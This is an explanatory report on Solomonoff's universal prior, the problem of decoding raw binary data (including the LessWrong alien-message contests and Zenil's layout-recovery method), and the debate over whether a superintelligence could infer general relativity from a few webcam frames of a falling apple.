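Defenders of the universal prior can reply that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. If some computable source generates the data, then with probability 1 the predictions of all universal priors converge as the data accumulate. They also reply that although nobody can compute the prior exactly, people can approximate it, for instance by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Researchers have trained neural networks on the output of random programs to approximate it.

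Neth argues that the two replies can't be combined, because computable approximations do not always converge. If one prior gives zero probability to something to which the other gives positive probability, the two may never converge, however much data there is. Full universal priors avoid this problem because the machine that defines each one can interpret the other's programs. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation must fail on some computable sequence, and two approximations can fail on different ones.

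A defender can therefore either keep convergence and accept that no actual scientist or computer can use the prior, or recommend an approximation, in which case the choice of machine may matter forever. Sterkenburg points out a further problem with the second option. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a machine and resource limits so that the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's.

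Approximations could still be useful despite the dilemma, because two good ones may well agree on every kind of data that anyone cares about. But knowing that they agree requires some knowledge of which kinds of data are likely to turn up, and the universal prior was meant to replace that sort of knowledge.

### Putting science in front of the data

Rathmanner and Hutter make the more practical proposal of giving the learner a long string y of background knowledge, followed by the short string x, and having it continue the combined string. In the extreme case, y contains all of science. The combined string is long even if x is short, so they think the choice of machine will hardly affect the prediction. One can also supply y as an extra input to the reference machine and measure the length of programs that can use it, which is nearly equivalent in theory.

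Learning a prior from earlier data is probably the best available answer for a learner in a familiar world. Physicists interpret a short table of measurements using their knowledge of which laws worked before, not just a preference for short programs. Any two reasonable machines would learn much the same physics from a large enough library, and would then interpret the table in much the same way.

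The library's length alone does not provide this protection, though. A billion bits of science are no evidence against a grue-like machine that flips its output after the billionth bit, and specifying that position takes only about 30 bits. The library can settle only disagreements that appear within it, so one still has to rule out in advance strange machines that diverge later.

The universal prior was supposed to determine what a learner should believe before it had any knowledge, but this proposal requires knowledge first. A learner that has only a file from an unknown world has no such knowledge to use as y. If people give it a y from their own world, that y will include their origin facts.

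### Averaging over machines

If there is no good reason to choose one universal machine as the reference, a learner might use all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, preprint, August 2026) develops this idea. Its learner has a hyperprior, a set of weights over universal machines, and predicts with the weighted average of their priors. When it sees a data set, it increases the relative weight of the machines that predicted the data well.

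Young proves that this learner's errors are also bounded. Suppose a data set consists of independent samples from one source, and the hyperprior gives the machine that generates them a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰. The learner's total loss then exceeds that machine's by less than 50 bits. Over a million samples, the excess averages less than 0.00005 bits per sample.

The paper's central theorem gives less hope of avoiding the choice of machine. Young shows that averaging over universal machines yields exactly the class of ordinary universal priors. Every average is the prior of some single machine, and one can obtain any machine's prior as an average by putting nearly all the weight on a slightly altered version of that machine. The alteration is chosen to cancel out the other machines' contributions.

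The learner also cannot weight the machines equally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights would all be zero. Some machines must get more weight than others, and Young says that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. The theorem does imply that if a special class of natural machines is better for induction, arbitrary averages cannot reach it, because they lead back to the full class.

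Young's account of training is perhaps more useful. Updating the hyperprior on a data set is equivalent to replacing the reference machine with one on which that data set is simpler. On this account, experience can supply a sensible notion of simplicity, but one suited to the world the experience came from.

### How much of the work does simplicity do?

Sterkenburg denies that any prior is universal, including Solomonoff's. A universal method should learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable so that someone could use it. Putnam's argument shows that no method meets both conditions. Solomonoff's defenders might say that his prior comes as close as possible. Sterkenburg answers that if both conditions really are requirements, we should conclude that there is no universal method.

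He also questions whether the error bound supports a preference for simplicity. The only fact the proof uses about the true source is that its weight is not zero. If a prior gives the true source a weight w, the total error is at most ln(1/w), whatever the reason for choosing w. Someone could list all the computable sources with complicated ones near the top, give them steadily decreasing weights, and still get a finite bound for every one. The weights 2⁻ᴷ give the smallest bounds to the sources that are simple on the chosen machine. This is an advantage if the world's sources tend to be simple on that machine, which the proof does not establish.

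The advice to prefer simple hypotheses also rules out little, because every prior corresponds to some code, and so every computable predictor already prefers simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg applies this point to the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured in untrained networks. He finds the result interesting but treats it as evidence of a particular inductive bias, and he wants researchers to ask which kinds of data suit that bias.

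## How much must a learner know about computers to read raw data?

The universal prior starts from a string of bits, but worlds do not produce bits directly. An instrument takes measurements, and a computer records them in a file using some encoding. A learner must undo that encoding before it can find laws in the file. People have used public contests and automatic methods to test how hard this is.

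### The steps from bits to a picture

A colour photograph of 1,280 by 720 pixels, stored as raw pixel values, takes up about 22 million bits. Each pixel has three eight-bit numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue. A learner that knows none of this has to work out how many bits make up each number, how many numbers make up each pixel, what those numbers represent, and the width and height of the image.

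The word length is the number of bits in each number. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and similar numbers often begin with the same bits. So the learner can compare the file with a copy of itself, shifting the copy one bit at a time and counting how often their bits match. Matches will jump at a shift of 24 bits, which lines up each number with the number for the same colour in the next pixel.

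Numbers stored in more than one byte (eight bits) also have a byte order, and a learner that assumes the wrong order will read a smooth series as a jagged one. For example, two-byte readings of 255, 256 and 257 become 65,280, 1 and 257.

The number format determines which value a group of bits stands for. The usual format for fractions, 64-bit floating point, has one bit for the sign, 11 for the scale and 52 for the digits. The 64 bits that mean 1.3 in this format would mean about 4.6 quintillion if read as a whole number.

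Channels are the separate quantities stored for each pixel, such as red, green and blue. The bytes 255, 0, 0 repeated four times could be four red pixels. If each pixel also has a fourth channel for opacity, the same bytes are one solid red pixel and two invisible ones. If there are three channels but each number takes sixteen bits, they are two red pixels with a trace of green.

Most files also begin with a header, which software uses to process the rest. A learner that cannot read the header sees a run of unrelated bits that shifts the start of everything else.

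Compression is harder to undo because it removes the regularities that all these tests depend on. A well-compressed picture looks like coin tosses without the right decompressor. Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), in *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, therefore advise anyone writing to a stranger to send the message uncompressed. Encryption is even harder to undo. A million zeros encrypted with a password have a short description, consisting of the cipher, the password and an instruction to print zeros. The universal prior therefore gives the encrypted file far more weight than a random one, but nobody without the password could find that description in practice.

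### Finding the row width

Once the learner has the numbers, it needs to know how many make up a row. In most pictures a pixel resembles the one below it, so the right width makes vertical neighbours similar. Here are twelve brightness values from a tiny picture:

10, 50, 90, 20, 12, 52, 88, 22, 14, 51, 91, 21

Rows of four put 12 below the first 10, and 52 below 50. Rows of three put 20 below 10, and 12 below 50. The learner can average the differences between all vertical neighbours at each width:

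| Row width | Average difference between vertical neighbours |
|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 53.8 |

The correct width is clearly four, but a width of eight, which leaves the last row half empty, scores 1.75, slightly better than four. Multiples of the true width do well because skipping a whole row still lands in the same column. The learner therefore needs a further rule, such as taking the smallest width that scores well.

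The test assumes that the world is fairly smooth and that the sender stored the picture row by row. It cannot show which way up the picture goes, because turning it over leaves every difference the same. It also cannot show that the numbers are brightness values, since heights on a map would pass too.

### Can a learner try every format?

In 2022, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, debated how much a learner could work out from such tests. One side held that a picture from a modern camera contains a lot of information that is easy to decode. On this view, a patient programmer from another universe would notice that the numbers almost repeat after each row, then try different layouts and keep the most regular one.

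The other side replied that "try different layouts" would require an enormous search. Suppose each pixel has 64 bits, with 63 gaps between them. Dividing the bits among three channels means cutting at two of the gaps, which allows 63 × 62 ÷ 2 = 1,953 formats. Four channels allow 39,711 and five allow 595,665. If the number of channels is also unknown, any set of gaps could be cut, which allows 2⁶³ formats, or about 9 quintillion. The learner would have to repeat the search for other pixel sizes and header lengths. On this view, programmers can read unknown files because they already know the few formats that people use, and a superintelligence would rely on the same knowledge.

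The defenders answered that nobody should treat all these formats as equally likely, which amounts to a prior over encodings. A pixel with 2 bits for red, 54 for green and 5 for blue is possible, but no sensible designer would choose it. The defender who gave this example admitted not knowing whether the reasonable formats were few enough to search, and made a discouraging comparison with passwords, where the 200 most common account for only a little over 4% of those in use.

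The count is correct, but it measures computing time, not a shortage of evidence. Singling out one format among 9 quintillion takes 63 bits of evidence, plus a few more for confidence, and a file of 22 million bits could easily supply them. The learner also only has to compare different readings of one file, and there are far fewer of those than possible pictures. This answers the sceptics' other objection, that a smoothness score cannot identify the right picture because there are far more possible pictures than possible scores.

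A learner can also avoid most of the search if it can test one step at a time. Once it knows that the pattern repeats every 64 bits, it can record how often each of the 64 positions changes from one pixel to the next. The leading bits of a channel change rarely and the trailing bits change often, so the rate usually drops where a new channel begins. That takes 64 measurements instead of 9 quintillion trials. The shortcut fails if a partly correct guess looks no better than a wrong one, as happens with encryption and often with compression. The row width is easy to find in either case, because 921,600 pixels can form only 117 different complete rectangles.

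### A file of 2,095 numbers

The dispute led to contests in the spirit of Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. One organiser posted a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA. Readers had two weeks to find a short program that generates the file, and they solved it in two days.

Participants first looked for patterns in the bits and found that bits 64 places apart agreed 68% of the time, against 55% for adjacent bits, which suggested groups of 64. The last six bits of each group were always identical, and the bit before them was always their opposite. These bits are part of the scale in the floating-point format, and they follow this pattern whenever the numbers are neither huge nor tiny. One participant wrongly suspected that the pattern came from a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule, or from extra bits that the aliens had added to mark the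 groups.

Another participant recognised the format and found 2,095 numbers between −4 and 4.2, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. Some numbers were half of earlier ones, and some came in pairs that differed only in sign. A solver worked out the rule from these clues.

The program reads its own output from the beginning, taking the next two numbers, x and y, at each step. If either is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, the program appends x/2 to the list and moves forward one place. Otherwise it appends xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves forward two places. For example, 1.3 and 2.1 produce 0.65, then 2.1 and −0.5 produce 1.05, and then −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The solver's program reproduced the file exactly.

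The solver said that knowing the number format had saved a lot of time, and the organiser later regretted choosing such a familiar one. The file also contained every number the program had used, whereas an instrument records only a small part of what happens around it. The contest shows that people can quickly recover a simple rule when they can see all of its working. It gives little evidence about whether they can work out what data means, because the numbers in the file did not measure anything.

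### A photograph from an invented transmitter

Another organiser tried to imitate a real transmission. The file held 16,800,688 bits, which aliens had supposedly sent into space by accident. The bits came in groups of seven, with six data bits and a parity bit, which lets the receiver detect errors. In most of the file, the parity bit made the number of 1s in each group even. The data bits from four groups formed one 24-bit value.

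The file consisted of a 78-bit opening signal, 87 groups of header, 600,000 values and one spare bit. The values imitated the output of a camera with a colour filter. Each point on such a camera's sensor records only red, green or blue, in a repeating pattern two points wide and two high, and software then estimates the missing colours.

One participant got a recognisable picture after about an hour and a half by opening the file in an ordinary image editor, treating the groups as grey pixels and keeping every fourth one. The picture showed a bismuth crystal, although the participant still misunderstood the parity bits. The organiser had expected people to work out the transmission format before they could see anything, and remarked that the hard part is over once the picture is visible. Partly wrong decoding often still produces a recognisable picture, so the solver could tell which guesses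 to keep.

The file also tested a prediction. One of the defenders had expected the shortest programs for such data to contain a model of the scene and a way of rendering it, plus a table of corrections, and not to resemble general-purpose compressors. These were the best results that the main solver reported:

| Method | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| No compression | 2,100,086 |
| General-purpose compressor on the original file | 760,584 |
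| General-purpose compressor after rearranging the data | 713,248 |
| Compressor written for this file, headers not included | 712,439 |

Knowing the structure saved 48,145 bytes, or about 6%. This figure understates the gain, because the organiser had added random noise that takes at least 465,255 bytes to record unless someone can reproduce the random number generator. Excluding those bytes, the compressed size fell from about 295,000 bytes to 247,000, or by a sixth. With another compressor, removing the parity bits and headers made the result slightly larger.

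None of these methods used a model of the crystal, the lamp or the lens. The solver thought that a three-dimensional model would take up more space than it saved for one photograph, but might save space overall with dozens or hundreds of views. The defender had claimed to be able to beat the best general compressors on such a file, but withdrew the claim. The prediction therefore failed here, although the test was not quite fair, because the organiser had started from a stock JPEG photograph, which had already lost some of the detail that a real sensor would record.

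### A program that nobody has recovered

A third contest, *Challenge* (2022), subtitled "A Much More Alien Message", asked for a short program that generates another binary file. According to the hints, the original script was about as long as the solution to the number contest and used only integer arithmetic, logic, flow control and arrays. It took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author wrote, "I'd be shocked if anyone solved this one." As of May 2024, nobody had posted a solution under the announcement, and the author had not published the script there.

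The lack of a solution is weak evidence, since few people may have tried. One commenter thought that many had used up their effort and interest on the previous contest. But the author's explanation of the difficulty is plausible. In the number contest, each value was a simple function of two earlier values, so a solver could confirm part of the rule before knowing the rest. A long computation can hide its intermediate steps, so the output of an almost correct program may look nothing like the file. Testing a million candidate programs at ten minutes each would take 19 years. The author suggested that a faster programming language could cut the running time a hundredfold, but the tests would still take about ten weeks. The universal prior gives a short program a large weight no matter how long the program takes to run or find.

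Another commenter advised future organisers to leave a recognisable regularity in every layer of the encoding, so that solvers can tell whether they are making progress. The commenter also pointed out that a list of 0s and 1s leaves out part of the problem, because a real receiver would have a noisy recording and would have to work out how the signal carried symbols and how many kinds there were. Aliens also might not see three colours, or rely on sight at all.

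### What the solvers already knew

Nobody entered these contests without experience of human computers and cameras. Each successful step combined a regularity in the file with something the solvers already knew:

| Step | Regularity in the file | What the solvers already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the 2,095 numbers | Groups of 64 bits with predictable endings | The standard floating-point format |
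| Removing the transmission format | Groups of seven bits with an even number of 1s | Parity bits and headers |
| Seeing a picture | Similar neighbours at one row width | Image editors and what photographs look like |
| Restoring the colours | A repeating two-by-two pattern | Camera filters and their usual colours |
| Naming the object | Shapes and colours | Bismuth crystals and searchable stock photographs |

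A learner without this knowledge could still find the regularities in the middle column. It might invent something like the floating-point format, because interpreting the bits that way turns awkward groups of them into simple numbers. The contests cannot show how long this would take, but experienced contestants needed hours or days with some feedback at each step.

Solvers do not need to know the particular machine. In an ACM Queue challenge, contestants received only the contents of a computer's permanent memory, and the organiser avoided any processor they might have heard of. A group solved it in five days. But people had designed both the machine and its software for practical use, so the group could still expect familiar engineering habits.

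### Zenil's method for recovering dimensions

In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to recover a message's layout without such knowledge. They tested their method on the message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. Its 1,679 bits form a picture 23 pixels wide and 73 high, with simple drawings of a person, DNA and the telescope. Because 23 and 73 are prime, a receiver who factorised 1,679 would have only two rectangles to try, but the method does not use this clue.

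The decoding method arranges the bits at every candidate width, estimates the complexity of each arrangement and looks for sharp drops. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the main estimate, the block decomposition method, cuts each arrangement into small blocks, such as four bits by four. The researchers had already run trillions of tiny programs, according to *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023), and recorded their outputs. A block that many of these programs produce counts as simple. Block decomposition sums the complexities of the different blocks and adds only a little for repeats. It can therefore detect some patterns that comparing neighbouring bits would miss.

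For six images of different kinds, the method always ranked the correct width among the top three candidates, and it ranked it first for four of them. For about 80% of 102 photographs, the correct dimensions had the lowest complexity. A set of yes-or-no rules combining three measures picked out every correct answer, but Zenil and colleagues fitted those rules to the same photographs and warned against applying them to others. For a three-dimensional scan of a knee, the method ranked a mirror image first and the correct knee second.

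Some of these results depend on help that a receiver would not have. Before flattening the photographs into streams, the researchers replaced each pixel with a six-by-six block of identical pixels. This makes the patterns easier to find, but doing it to a stream requires knowing where the rows end, so the sender would have to do it.

The choice of score also matters. Zenil and Uthamacumaran (2026), in *Reconstruction of Geometric and Structural Aspects of Undeciphered Messages by Information-theoretic Methods*, scanned the Arecibo message at widths from 10 to 100. The raw complexity score gave a width of 11. It gave the correct width, 23, only after they adjusted it for the shape of the array, and they settled on that adjustment after an exploratory scan of a message whose width they knew. Scans of shuffled bits had no minimum as strong, so the signal at 23 is probably real. But someone with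 an unknown message could not have checked the raw score against the correct width to see that it was misleading.

They also inverted some of the bits at random, in 99 trials at each level of noise:

| Bits inverted | Width 23 ranked first | Width 23 in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 100% |
| 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 5% | 42% | 85% |
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 15% | 9% | 19% |

With little noise, the method usually gives a short list that a person can check by eye. Hutson reported that the width stood out even when a quarter of the bits were wrong. These newer trials used a different version of the score and found that the method tolerated much less noise.

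Zenil's group describes the method as independent of the encoding, the programming language and any prior probability distribution. The theorem behind this claim concerns messages that grow without limit. One of its conditions, as Zenil and Uthamacumaran restate it, is that the message's complexity, once its layout is known, grows more slowly than the logarithm of its length. An ordinary photograph does not meet this condition, because every extra pixel adds some noise. Zenil and Uthamacumaran acknowledge that they have not established the conditions for any of the finite inscriptions they studied. For a single short file, the answer can still depend on the choice of estimate, much as it can depend on the choice of reference machine.

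The method of Zenil and colleagues also assumes that the sender is not trying to deceive the receiver and that both want to find common ground. Natural data are not meant to deceive, but no one has arranged them to be easy to read.

### How much of the meaning did anyone recover?

Zenil's group sometimes says that a message gets its meaning in its original layout. This report treats layout as structure rather than meaning. The group itself says that the drawings in the Arecibo message would be practically impossible to recognise without human context. Hutson makes the same point about a message from aliens, in which a shape might be a body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

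Undeciphered writing separates structure from meaning even more clearly. The Phaistos Disc, a clay object from Bronze Age Crete, has stamped signs on both faces, with lines that divide them into groups. Zenil and Uthamacumaran trained a program on the dividing lines of each face and used it to predict those of the other. It found 16 of 29 lines on one face and 20 of 30 on the other, compared with about seven expected by chance. The faces therefore share some rule about where groups begin and end. The result doesn't show what any sign means or whether a group is a word.

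People in the photograph contest identified the metal, and one of them found another copy of the stock photograph online. But the file supplied only the shapes and a repeating pattern of values, without specifying which values were red. The solvers could name the metal because of their experience of this world. When programmers face an unknown format without such clues, they usually feed known inputs to the software that writes it and watch which bytes change. A learner with only a fixed file cannot do this.

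One participant in the LessWrong dispute imagined a file that records the pressure at the Hubble Space Telescope once a second for two weeks and consists of 1,209,600 zero bytes. As with the thermometer's file, finding a short description would not reveal what the numbers measure. A person might notice that the number of bytes equals the number of seconds in two weeks, but only if they already knew the length of the Earth's day and how people divide it.

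## How much physics can be deduced from a few frames of video?

After decoding a video file into pictures, a learner still has to find the laws behind the motion in them. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known argument that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, could do this with very little data. When he interrupts the story to draw a moral, he makes a claim about a falling apple that readers have disputed ever since.

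### A message in the stars

In the story, people are much cleverer than real people, and about one in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One day, stars begin to change in brightness. Roughly every second, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. If brighter is one symbol and dimmer the other, the changes form a string of bits. Nobody knows who is sending it or why.

The bits fall into groups of 32. The first two groups differ in only 7 positions, whereas random groups would differ in about 16. The string nearly repeats after 512 groups, so researchers lay it out in rows of 512 groups. When the stars stop flickering after about seven weeks, the researchers have 4,194,304 bits, which fill 256 rows. The resulting grid resembles a picture, except that neighbours within a row are more alike than neighbours within a column.

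Years later, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton. To guard against overfitting, the researchers show only the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data, then test the students' theories on the other 224. The students arrive at the same two theories and do no better.

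A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Within its first 128 bits, the researchers see that it fits small motions of objects in the five-dimensional space and matches none of the leading automata. Physicists then write equations for the motion. The third grid supplies second derivatives, which describe how the motion changes, and the physicists have to revise their equations heavily. The fourth grid adds little because third derivatives turn out not to matter, and later grids look almost exactly as expected.

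The story is fiction, so it can only make a conclusion seem plausible. Its researchers also have a large advantage over a learner with no experience, because they grew up in a world with objects, motion and its own physics. One early reader objected that the researchers decode the alien world by modifying the physics they already know. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by arguing that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional space projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. That is a good reason to think the mathematicians could come up with the right hypothesis, but a weaker reason to think they would find it likely.

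### The claim and the limit on information

Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky says the theory would perhaps not be the dominant hypothesis, compared with Newtonian mechanics, but still "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

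He accepts that a finite amount of data limits what anyone can learn. On average, one more bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. For example, suppose all of a learner's hypotheses make definite predictions about the next bit, and those predicting a 1 have a total probability of 1/8. A 1 would eliminate 7/8 of the probability and a 0 would eliminate 1/8, so the expected share eliminated is 1/8 × 7/8 + 7/8 × 1/8, or about 22%. This share is largest, at one half, when both values are equally likely.

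Yudkowsky also notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation across the worlds the learner considers probable. (Strictly, the bit and the quantity must be independent, because related quantities can have zero correlation.)

This limit does not rule out his claim. Three uncompressed frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels hold about 66 million bits, far more than it takes to write down the known laws of physics. But those bits need not be evidence about gravity. For example, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records hardly more useful information than a toy camera would.

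The claim conflates three questions: whether the learner can form the hypothesis, whether it can rank that hypothesis highly, and whether it can find the hypothesis with finite computation.

### What three frames fix

Suppose the centre of the apple is 100 pixels below the top of the picture in the first frame, 112 in the second and 130 in the third. It moves 12 pixels and then 18, so the second difference is 18 − 12 = 6 pixels per frame squared. Three positions give only this one measurement of acceleration.

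The learner knows neither the scale nor the frame rate, so it cannot tell from the apple's positions alone whether the apple is falling on Earth or on the Moon. If the apple accelerates at 6 pixels per frame squared, a metre at its distance covers 550 pixels, and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the acceleration is 6 × 30² ÷ 550, or about 9.8 metres per second squared, as on Earth. If the camera takes only about 12 frames a second, the same positions give about 1.6 metres per second squared, as on the Moon.

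Three positions also cannot show that the acceleration is constant, because a curve of constant acceleration passes through any three points. Here are three rules that fit the apple exactly:

| Frame | Constant acceleration | Each step 1.5 times the last | Steadily growing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 154 | 157 | 160 |

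The learner may prefer constant acceleration because it is simple, but that preference comes from its prior. A fourth frame would be the first test of that assumption, much as the fourth grid is in the story. The story's third grid is more informative than the apple's third frame because it presumably shows many objects in different places, and the physicists can compare their accelerations.

Later frames help less and less. If the errors in the measured positions are independent, the 21st frame reduces the uncertainty in the acceleration by about 12%, and the 2,001st by about 0.1%. In a picture 720 pixels high, this apple would drop out of view by the 14th frame anyway.

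The frames show more than the apple's position. If the apple turns slightly between frames, marks near the middle of its image move further than those near the edge, while some marks vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, a learner could infer that the red patch is a solid, three-dimensional object. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, who wrote a detailed reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, grants that two frames might be enough. A defender of Yudkowsky thought the shadows in a single frame would be enough.

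### An apple in an accelerating room

Titotal objects that the frames show things accelerating downwards but not why. On a spaceship whose engines accelerate it steadily upwards, the floor would rise to meet a dropped apple, and a camera fixed to the wall would record the same positions as on Earth. The frames would also fit a world where the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or one where objects simply accelerate downwards unless something stops them.

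Newton's explanation is that masses attract each other. To apply it here, the learner must assume that an object exists outside the picture, about 10^25 times as massive as anything in it, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in view. Titotal considers this much less simple than the alternatives. A defender replied that any sensible learner would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, and that someone who had thought of attraction between masses could well go on to think of planets. This is a fair account of how the learner might form the idea, but it does not make the idea more probable than the accelerating room.

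Even a learner that had settled on Newton's theory could not determine much about the planet. The apple's mass cancels out, leaving an acceleration of GM/R², where G is the gravitational constant, M the planet's mass and R the distance to its centre. A planet twice as wide and four times as massive would produce the same fall. The learner also could not tell from the frames that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. An apple one metre closer to the ground accelerates faster by about three parts in ten million, which would change the second difference by two millionths of a pixel.

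The blade of grass poses a similar problem. How far it droops depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff takes the same shape. Titotal adds that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that a webcam cannot capture.

### Two apples and the planet Mercury

With two apples in view, the learner could look for their attraction to each other. Titotal imagines apples of 0.1 kg placed half a metre apart and concludes that the attraction is far too weak to detect. The conclusion is right, but several of the figures are wrong. The force is

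G × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

and dividing it by the mass of 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. Titotal seems to have left out this division, and the error carries over into two other figures:

| Quantity | Figure in the reply | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
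| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 1 angstrom | 13 angstroms |
| Time until they collide, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |

Three frames at 30 a second span a fifteenth of a second. In that time, gravity would move each apple towards the other by less than a thousandth of an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the apples. To measure the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed some that weighed about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

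In principle, a better clue is that the apples' paths converge slightly, because both fall towards the centre of the Earth. This would not happen in the accelerating room. The effect is about 14,000 times as strong as the apples' mutual attraction, but it would still bring them less than two nanometres closer over the three frames, or about a millionth of a pixel.

Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Titotal cites the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and puts its difference from Newton's prediction at 38 arcseconds a century. The accepted figure is 43, which general relativity also predicts. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so astronomers needed very precise records over a long period. For an apple near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by at most about one part in a billion.

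### Considered or believed?

Titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a fairly high one after one frame each of an apple and some grass. Yudkowsky claimed only that it would consider general relativity, and a learner can consider a theory it thinks improbable.

But the weaker claim may be too easy to satisfy. A learner using the universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight before it sees any data. If the equations of general relativity can be written as a program, the learner is already "considering" them before the first frame, along with every other program. For the claim to mean anything, the theory must be on a list short enough for the learner to examine each entry.

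Yudkowsky himself explains why it is hard for the correct hypothesis to get onto such a list. In *Einstein's Arrogance* he argues that a mind cannot pick it out, even as a hunch, without evidence that points to it. As in his lottery example, picking out one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence. A learner that can examine a million candidates (about 2²⁰) needs only about 7 bits to cut the 100 million to a list of that size. A superintelligence might well examine vastly more candidates than a physicist can, which is the best argument for reading "considered" generously.

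Defenders also point out that the laws are short, while a few frames contain megabytes. One guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte of Python code, and another estimated that a simulation of objects obeying it would take under 500 lines, given unlimited computing power. But to reproduce the frames, the learner must also describe the apple, the light and the camera, and the bridge rules connecting them to the pixels. These descriptions may take far more bits than the laws.

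### Which theory starts ahead?

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same fall, so the likelihood ratio between them is almost exactly 1, and the three frames barely change their relative odds from the prior. One defender argued that general relativity might have a higher prior probability than Newton's theory, or at least an equal one. Its field equations fit on one line, and they might look like the natural choice to a mind that knew the mathematics of curved spaces as well as people know that of flat ones.

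Critics replied that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and is far easier to compute. The defender answered that simplicity is separate from ease of computation, since physicists call some theories simple even though nobody can solve their equations in general. That seems right for a prior based on description length, which ignores running time. But Einstein's equation fits on one line only because its symbols stand for long definitions, and whether those definitions count towards its length depends on the reference machine. A machine with curved geometry built in would favour Einstein's theory more than one with flat geometry built in.

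A third candidate, the rule "everything in view accelerates downwards at a constant rate", beats both in this case because it gives the same pixels without any theory of why. If general relativity took 500 bits more to state, the prior odds against it would be 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ to 1, and the falling apple would not improve them. The 500 is only an illustration, but any realistic figure would leave the odds heavily against general relativity.

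Defenders have two ways to narrow this gap. One is to reason from the theory's coherence. A learner that had arrived at Newton's theory of gravity might be dissatisfied that gravity acts instantly across empty space, look for a theory in which influences travel at a limited speed, and so reach relativity. Leibniz objected to Newton's absolute space on similarly abstract grounds, long before any experiment required a replacement. The accelerating room could also be a clue, since Einstein started from the observation that a person in such a room could not tell acceleration from gravity. This reasoning could lead the learner to consider general relativity, but it starts from a theory of gravity that the frames do not establish.

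The other is to use everything else in the picture. Light, colour and solid matter all need explaining, and one theory that covers many facts can be shorter than a separate rule for each. A learner might work from the behaviour of light to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. The lens bends different colours by different amounts, which might also help. But a webcam records only three values per pixel, and the learner cannot reconstruct a full spectrum from them. Each value is the total light passing through a filter whose properties the learner does not know. Most of what the frame shows depends on the physics of light and atoms, so a learner that succeeded this way would have better evidence for that physics than for Einstein's theory of gravity.

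Some defenders went further and proposed that the learner consider which laws allow apples, grass and camera-builders to exist. Pure Newtonian mechanics probably does not, because it would not allow stable chemistry. To use this evidence, the learner would have to simulate how life arises under different laws. It would also have to assume that the picture came from a real apple, but titotal's two example pictures were computer graphics.

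### How little data did Einstein have?

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that human scientists use evidence inefficiently. In *Einstein's Speed* he says that Einstein invented general relativity with almost no experimental data. If a person could do that, a better reasoner might need even less data.

Einstein developed general relativity with few new experiments but a great deal of existing evidence. He knew that Newton's law described the planets almost perfectly, that objects of different mass fall at the same rate, and that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had led to special relativity. Both sides of the falling-apple dispute came to agree that general relativity is a much more natural hypothesis to someone who knows these facts than to someone who has only seen three pictures.

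In *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, Smolin (2015) also rejects the popular account in which Einstein found the theory by following beautiful mathematics. In Smolin's reading, Einstein followed physical insights, which came from demanding a coherent account of how nature works. He spent more than a year on a wrong version of the theory and abandoned it partly because it failed to match Mercury's observed orbit.

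Einstein's success may also be a misleading example. A commenter on *Einstein's Arrogance* remarked that most theorists believe they have the right theory and are wrong, so Einstein might just have been lucky. His case shows that someone with centuries of physics behind him can get far with few new measurements, but it gives little support to the idea that the same reasoning would work starting from only a few frames of webcam video.

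### The cost of searching

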